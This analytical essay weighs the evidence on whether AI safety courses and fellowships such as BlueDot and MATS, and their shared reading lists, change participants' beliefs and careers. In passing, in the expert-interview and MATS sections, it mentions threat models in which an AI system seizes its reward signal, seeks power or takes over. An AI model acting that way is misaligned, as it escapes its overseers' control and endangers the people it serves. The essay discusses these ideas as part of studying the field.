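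A summer programme for mostly undergraduate students, run by the Center for AI Safety in 2022, had a stronger result. According to Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered, because the final payment depended on it, but the survey left out the 41 students who had dropped out. If none of those students had come to think AI safety more important, the share would fall from 70% to 42%.

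Woodside, who managed the programme, would have liked to include more counterarguments, such as those of the AI forecaster Katja Grace. When nearly all students change their views in the same direction, the cause may be good arguments or a one-sided selection of readings, and the survey cannot distinguish between them. Students also had lectures, programming assignments, teaching assistants and guest speakers, so even a perfect measure of their beliefs would not show how much the conceptual readings contributed.

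University courses have similar problems. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) evaluated a seven-week course in Japan with an anonymous final questionnaire, which 19 of 35 students returned. About 84% of respondents said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. The course covered interpretability and governance and included a guest talk on agent foundations, so it would have been a good place to ask which approaches students found promising. However, the five rated questions covered students' learning, participation and satisfaction.

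No published study seems to have measured what people think of alignment research agendas both before and after a course. The closest evidence is occasional remarks in feedback. One participant in the 2021 round, for example, credited the course with a new appreciation of "OpenAI-style safety research, as opposed to MIRI style". A canon might produce this kind of change, but a single remark doesn't show how common it was or whether other participants' views shifted the other way.

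### Where graduates work

Organisers care more about careers than opinions, and employment is easier to check. BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. It judged from their applications that 18 had been working on AI safety at the start. Its searches of LinkedIn and personal websites, together with a survey of graduates, suggested that 123 were doing so more or less full-time by early 2024.

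Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. BlueDot claims that the course helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had either planned a different career or done no career planning. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not have entered the field without the course, but its conclusion counts all of them.

The course cost about £440 a person, or £150,480 in total. The value BlueDot got for that money depends almost entirely on which graduates' outcomes it can credit to the course.

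| Graduates credited to the course | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone added to the field since the start | 105 | about £1,400 |
| All those with no earlier plan to enter it | 20 | about £7,500 |
| Only a bare majority of those 20 | 11 | about £13,700 |

The highest cost is almost ten times the lowest, for the same course and graduates. Even the bottom row may overstate the course's effect. Someone who had done no career planning had no earlier plan for the course to change, and applicants tend to be interested in the subject already. ChatGPT also came out between the applications and the follow-up, and it drew many people to AI safety who had never taken a course. But the table leaves out any help the course gave the 85, which could be valuable if it saved them a year or two.

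None of these figures is evidence about the readings in particular. BlueDot acknowledges that in 2022 it had "no idea if people were doing the readings" or who attended each session, so it cannot compare graduates from that year who read everything with those who skipped half. Its newer reading records would allow this comparison for later rounds, but keen participants probably read more and would be more likely to find work in the field anyway.

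An assessment of AI Safety Camp suggests that a programme can change participants' careers without being built around a syllabus. The camp puts newcomers into small teams that do a research project over several weeks. Its organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, to estimate how many new researchers it produces. Arb's two directors had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

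Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 past participants and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If nobody else among the 249 past participants would have said the same, the rate is 1.6%. Estimates from reasonable methods therefore ranged from under 2% to 21%. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5–10%, which implied a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher under the camp's proposed budgets.

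### The MATS surveys

MATS, which selects people who are further along, has surveyed its alumni more than once. In 2024, 72 people from its first four programmes responded, or 46% of those eligible. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. The share among everyone eligible could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't respond were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

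The figures on what MATS caused are less certain. Asked about their publications, 78% of respondents said that the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. MATS did not separate these two very different answers. About 30% would have come without a stipend, which suggests that they were committed to alignment before they arrived. When MATS asked fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme what they would otherwise have done that season, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned it with a mentor. People could give more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% expected to do alignment research anyway.

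In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 82% of respondents described their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said so of mentorship. In 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni and asked how the programme had helped. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The written summary of the 2025 survey ranks connections above skills, although more people named skills. None of the named answers was about readings or the weekly discussions of them. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effects, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply.

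If people credit their careers to peers and mentors, the texts they read may have had little effect on where they ended up working. The texts could still have influenced what they believe. Fellows learn which problems matter from mentors, who have their own reading habits, and an alumnus may remember the mentor after forgetting who wrote the essay they discussed.

### The missing comparison group

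In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined 17 talent programmes in the field, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with similar people who had not taken part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million by then, reported that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or explaining how it had counted them.

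The critic proposes comparing participants with the many applicants these programmes reject. Suppose a programme scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. People who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, but only those with 71 took part. If 40% of the people just above the cutoff and 30% of those just below it are working in AI safety 18 months later, the difference is a fair estimate of the effect of admission on applicants near the cutoff. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the information about jobs is public.

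A simple comparison would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of that size. Few programmes admit that many even over several years, so the critic suggested pooling data from all the programmes. Applicants would also need to consent to this use of their scores, or the programmes would need another legal basis for it.

A MATS staff member replied that the program's main aim is to speed talented people into the field, rather than to find people who would never have entered it. MATS's volunteer mentors choose their own fellows and would object to working with anyone but the strongest. The staff member also thought that advanced AI might be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort or an 18-month wait for results could be very harmful. These are fair objections to admitting people by lottery, which other commenters had suggested. But as the critic pointed out, they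 don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change whom MATS admits. Such a study could also measure whether MATS gets people into the field sooner.

Someone from another programme, ML4Good, raised a better objection. Its staff expect the top three participants in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of applicants near the cut-off would not measure the programme's effect on those three. The critic answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may make the least difference to them. Both could be right. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the critique and said it would try to include rejected applicants next time.

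A study comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one would estimate the effect of attending the programme, including the peers, the mentor and the line on a CV. It would be a poor test of the readings, because the leading courses put their syllabuses online and a keen applicant who was rejected might well read the whole list alone. If rejected applicants did so, the study would measure the effect of roughly everything the programme provides except the reading.

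Testing the effect of the readings requires giving different texts to similar people. BlueDot nearly did this in early 2023, when each discussion group chose between agent foundations and governance for its last week. If it had assigned the topics at random and asked everyone before and after how promising they found each agenda, it could have compared how views changed under each topic. Including people who did the readings without meeting would have helped separate the effect of the texts from that of the discussions. With 342 participants divided equally between two topics, a course could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on a typical five-point scale. If members of the same group of six influenced one another moderately, the smallest reliably detectable difference would rise to nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

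## Interviews, fieldwork and participants' testimony

Nobody has run an experiment like that. The remaining evidence is testimony from outsiders who have studied the community, from researchers they interviewed, and from people who did the readings and later wrote about them.

### The community's books

The best-known outside study is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in *First Monday* in 2024. They started work at Princeton in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into AI safety. On Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said she had known of the community for years as tightly clustered but marginal, and wanted to see how the money would affect it.

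One study describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the study examined four parts of the community: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography. It credits the study with identifying two sources of the community's influence, close-knit networks and shared jargon, and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

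The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student whose path shows how books, forums and careers reinforce one another. The student joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides to work on risks from AI. After taking a job building language models, the student spends evenings reading safety papers that others have posted on the same forums. Books lead students to the forums, discussion there leads to careers, and people in those careers write what later students read.

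In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that newcomers would read some blogs and perhaps *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, or William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the far future. She called these books the "canon" of the growing community.

This canon consists more of reasons to care about the long-term future than of alignment research. Ahmed later used the word differently. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues started a close reading of 94 papers from four "canonical" ones, all machine-learning papers from 2017 to 2022 about training AI systems on human preferences. They chose the four by their own judgement and because each had more than 1,000 citations.

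The two lists have no text in common. Both may be right, since people could enter the field through the books and cite the papers once they are working in it. But a citation count measures use by researchers, and a paper can have thousands of citations without anyone recommending it to a beginner.

The community may be less unified than the 2024 study suggests. The study's student is hypothetical, and although Ahmed and colleagues say the story approximates a real path, it does not establish how many people have followed it. Ahmed has since interviewed people who work on alignment, and was presenting preliminary findings by May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz. On the podcast she described most of her interviewees as very earnest, and said that not all of them identified as effective altruists. She had also met people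 who wore the movement's merchandise but told her they liked the community without really sharing its ideas. People can likewise read the movement's books without sharing its ideas.

Other scholars have found more variety. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and concluded that effective altruists' ambitions to direct research were "various and contested". *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps collaborations on AI safety publications. It identifies researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities to companies, so the community is not closed to academia, though it could still be closed to particular disciplines.

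The *First Monday* paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published, and that earlier reviewers had often found them too negative or too general about the people they described. The editors saw this as pressure not to criticise powerful groups. They may be right, but sympathetic reviewers are less likely to catch an overgeneralisation, a problem critics also see in AI safety forums.

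### Seventeen experts on the field's mistakes

Researchers inside the field make some of the same criticisms. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean of the non-profit FAR.AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

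The most common complaint, from nine people, was that the case for AI risk relied too much on abstract argument. McLean identifies the arguments as those in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the two works that came closest to common reading before 2020. Alex Turner, who had once worked through MIRI's study guide, gave an example from Bostrom's book. Bostrom warned that reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximise its reward, so the system would eventually take control of the reward signal. Turner replied that some systems might turn out this way, but that the method doesn't make it inevitable.

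Jamie Bernardi, the BlueDot co-founder, thought the older texts led people to expect an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas the leading systems get most of their ability from enormous amounts of data. Bernardi suggested that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people.

Evan Hubinger defended the theorists, arguing that when MIRI did much of its abstract work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He thought the best work was now all empirical, but that experiments had looked much less promising three or four years earlier.

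These answers are good evidence of a canon in the sense of shared reading, because people who complain that the field relies on two works must expect their colleagues to know both. They give little reason to think the canon determines anyone's views, since more than half the interviewees knew the standard arguments and thought the field trusted those arguments too much.

Insularity came next, raised by eight people. Two wanted more contact with universities, because so much alignment research appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where it gets less peer review. Two thought colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, and two thought colleagues undervalued other disciplines. Another two disliked the jargon, which they said put newcomers off, although one conceded that shorthand saves explaining the same idea repeatedly.

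Four people thought the field was too deferential. They worried that many of its members adopt the views of a small elite, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, and Turner spoke of "hero worship". Bernardi found this more worrying now that AI safety has a voice in government, since policy could end up resting on the judgement of very few people. This worry is compatible with Bernardi's wish for newcomers to share a set of terms, but it is hard to teach those terms in a course without encouraging trust in the people who coined them.

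McLean acknowledges several limits of his interviews. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Everyone he asked took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody then at MIRI was available. His counts are minimums, because a person who did not mention deference may not have thought of it during the conversation.

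A study this small can reveal common opinions but can't measure how common they are. Suppose McLean had drawn his 17 people at random, and that a fifth of all experts held some view and would mention it if asked. The chance that none of the 17 would mention it is 0.8 to the power of 17, or about 2%. If only one expert in 20 held the view, that chance would rise to 42%. When four people in 17 do mention something, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

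McLean was surprised by how much the experts disagreed. Seven accepted some version of the classic story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. He thinks outsiders may underestimate these splits. His sample would exaggerate them, though, because he had looked for people who disagreed.

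The four who complained of deference should also be treated with caution because they were mostly describing other people, which alignment researchers don't always do accurately. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, researchers generally said that alignment work and advances in AI capabilities were not mutually exclusive, but they wrongly predicted that the community as a whole would see the two as incompatible. A researcher's account of having deferred to Christiano is therefore better evidence than a claim that everyone else does.

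### Publishing on the forums

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, discusses the insularity complaint in more detail. It describes researchers who publish mainly, or at least first, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, and its moderators suggest earning existing members' trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A capable researcher who has published only in journals may therefore have to build a new reputation as a forum writer, and will probably have to learn the texts that forum readers know.

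David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that the people they wanted to reach were already working with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, has attracted many trainees from AI safety. Researchers in natural language processing, who had been studying the insides of language models separately, told the publication Transformer that these newcomers tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues.

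Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that the older community's conferences and workshops have struggled to attract the newer one, which prefers general machine-learning conferences and its own workshops. In 2023 the organisers of one of the older community's workshops invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel, where they discussed the divide. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and note that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars for it. A person whose interpretability readings all come from one side of this divide cannot tell from them which ideas the other side had first. Nobody seems to have counted how often ideas are rediscovered. Someone could check how many of the methods proposed in a year's forum posts appear in earlier papers that the posts do not cite.

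Researchers who skip peer review defend the practice by saying that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years see little point in waiting. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds, not only those in AI safety, post preprints first, and most people have seen the important papers on Twitter before the conference begins.

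Speed is a good reason to post work early but a weaker reason to read only colleagues' posts, because checking whether somebody has already tried a method takes an afternoon and may save months.

The article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has also given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI, including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. This gives the writer some incentive to go easy on the field. The article mostly doesn't, which makes its criticism a little more credible, though researchers' publishing habits may have been easier to criticise than the funder's choices.

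Many of the most prominent researchers in AI alignment credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field, which a comparison of syllabuses would not show. The writings they credit include *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction that an alignment course is unlikely to assign. The texts that bring people into the field may be largely separate from those that teach its research, and reading lists record only the second kind.

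### What graduates remember

In Clifford's *Thread*, people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals described what they got from it. One graduate had learned the vocabulary, the main threat scenarios and the rough approaches to solving the problem, and could "situate new facts into existing taxonomies". The graduate had also become better at noticing when prominent people disagree, but wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. The three resources this person kept returning to all came from outside the course.

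Another participant had hoped for arguments on both sides of whether AI threatens humanity's survival, but there were few, so the course "didn't change my mind much". It did change how this person read about AI afterwards, which felt like looking at an ecosystem through a better pair of glasses. A third got the most from using terms wrongly in discussion and being corrected, and worried that some approaches in the readings were out of date. A fourth had become much more motivated to work on the problem, but could not separate the course's effect from that of recent events.

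People who answer an open invitation like this have usually finished the course and have something to say about it, so their answers can't show what share of graduates felt the same. The answers do establish that these reactions occur, and they include details that the writer of a questionnaire would not have anticipated. For example, the surveys of course graduates included questions about whether they had become more worried, but none about whether they had acquired a mental filing system for ideas.

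The headings a course uses to organize the field may matter more for a canon than worry about AI does. If graduates sort each new paper under those headings, they could keep the course's picture of the field long after forgetting the readings, even if they agreed with none of them. They could also easily overlook a research agenda that has no heading of its own. Researchers could test this by asking graduates and people who learned the subject elsewhere to sort the same unfamiliar papers into groups, then comparing the results.

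### Giving up the standard arguments

Some researchers have described abandoning ideas they had once accepted from widely read texts. One of them, who joined OpenAI in 2021, wrote *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment research came to help AI companies build more capable systems. The essay gives Christiano's public writings much of the credit and blame for persuading the field to work on "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced systems built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence.

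The writer thinks Christiano was right that progress would be gradual and that existing methods would go a long way. But the essay argues that he mistakenly treated work on prosaic systems as the alternative to understanding intelligence, as if that understanding were useful only for building a safe AI from scratch. This left out the possibility of using a better theory to align the neural networks that companies were going to build anyway. The writer now favours that approach and is enthusiastic about agent foundations, which BlueDot's course has dropped.

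A second argument is that it might be safer to use up "overhangs" now, while AI systems are weaker. An overhang is an unused resource, such as cheap computing power, that a later discovery could exploit all at once, causing a sudden jump in what AI can do. The essay objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever part of AI progress they happened to be working on, and assumed that something else would hold the rest back. One group could use it to justify improving algorithms, another to justify increasing investment, and a third to justify raising public awareness. If each group speeds up a different part, nothing is left to slow progress down later.

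Christiano has disputed part of this history, arguing that training on human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's impact, but the writer finds that unconvincing. Either way, the essay shows that someone can absorb a framework from the field's most influential texts, work within it for years and then reject its basic categories.

It also suggests that the writer went along with the framework only partly because of the reading. The writer remembers strongly downvoting a forum post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably out of fear of alienating OpenAI, and is now horrified at having been so "sycophantic". Adding counter-arguments to a syllabus would do nothing about that fear.

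Like Turner, the writer is a prominent person who enjoys arguing in public, so neither case is a guide to how often this happens.

### Fellows who have not read the classics

Oliver Habryka, who helped launch the Alignment Forum, has nearly the opposite worry. He has said that by the end of a MATS programme half the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". A researcher who took part in the fourth and eighth rounds, in 2023 and 2025, thought this was sadly somewhat true. The researcher recalled that people deeply committed to the case for existential risk were the exception in both rounds, and that a few in the later round seemed never to have thought about it.

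The same researcher believes that safety researchers now read Christiano and Yudkowsky less than they used to. Fellows had to take an online course in safety fundamentals before the fourth round, but not before the eighth. The founders of Lens Academy make a similar complaint about newcomers to the field in general. Newcomers often cannot explain why alignment is hard, chris lons writes, even after encountering many of the field's ideas. Lens offers a course to fix this, so its founders have a motive to see the problem as serious.

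If Habryka is right, it is hard to argue that anyone is imposing a canon, because people are completing one of the field's most selective programmes without learning the argument that the older texts were written to make. Ahmed and colleagues could still have been right about 2022, when the field was much smaller. Applications to MATS have since risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and many of the new applicants will have heard about AI risk from the news or from using the technology, so the canon could have faded by 2025.

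The evidence for the complaint is thin. Habryka's "half" is an impression, and his ally weakened it by adding that most fellows were very concerned about existential risk. A significant minority of those polled in the eighth round had ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it was published. The former fellow proposed a better check, which was to ask applicants basic questions, such as why reinforcement learning might lead a system to seek power, without access to the internet or a language model. MATS could ask fellows the same questions at the start and end of a programme and have graders score the answers without knowing when each was written.

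Other people doubted that the answers would matter much. One argued that someone can build good tools for alignment research without believing that AI might kill everyone, and that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they need people with technical skill. Others replied that fellows who don't care about the risk will tend to follow money and prestige, which may lead them to jobs making AI more powerful.

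A participant in the fifth round of MATS was concerned that between a third and a half of its projects were on mechanistic interpretability. Many fellows were strong engineers who could not judge how useful the work was, so they relied on the judgment of a few senior researchers. MATS later reduced its focus on the topic, which the participant thought had saved the field from a worse outcome. McLean's interviewees blamed deference on the standing of a few famous writers, but these fellows were deferring to their mentors. Some of the older texts might have given them grounds to disagree.
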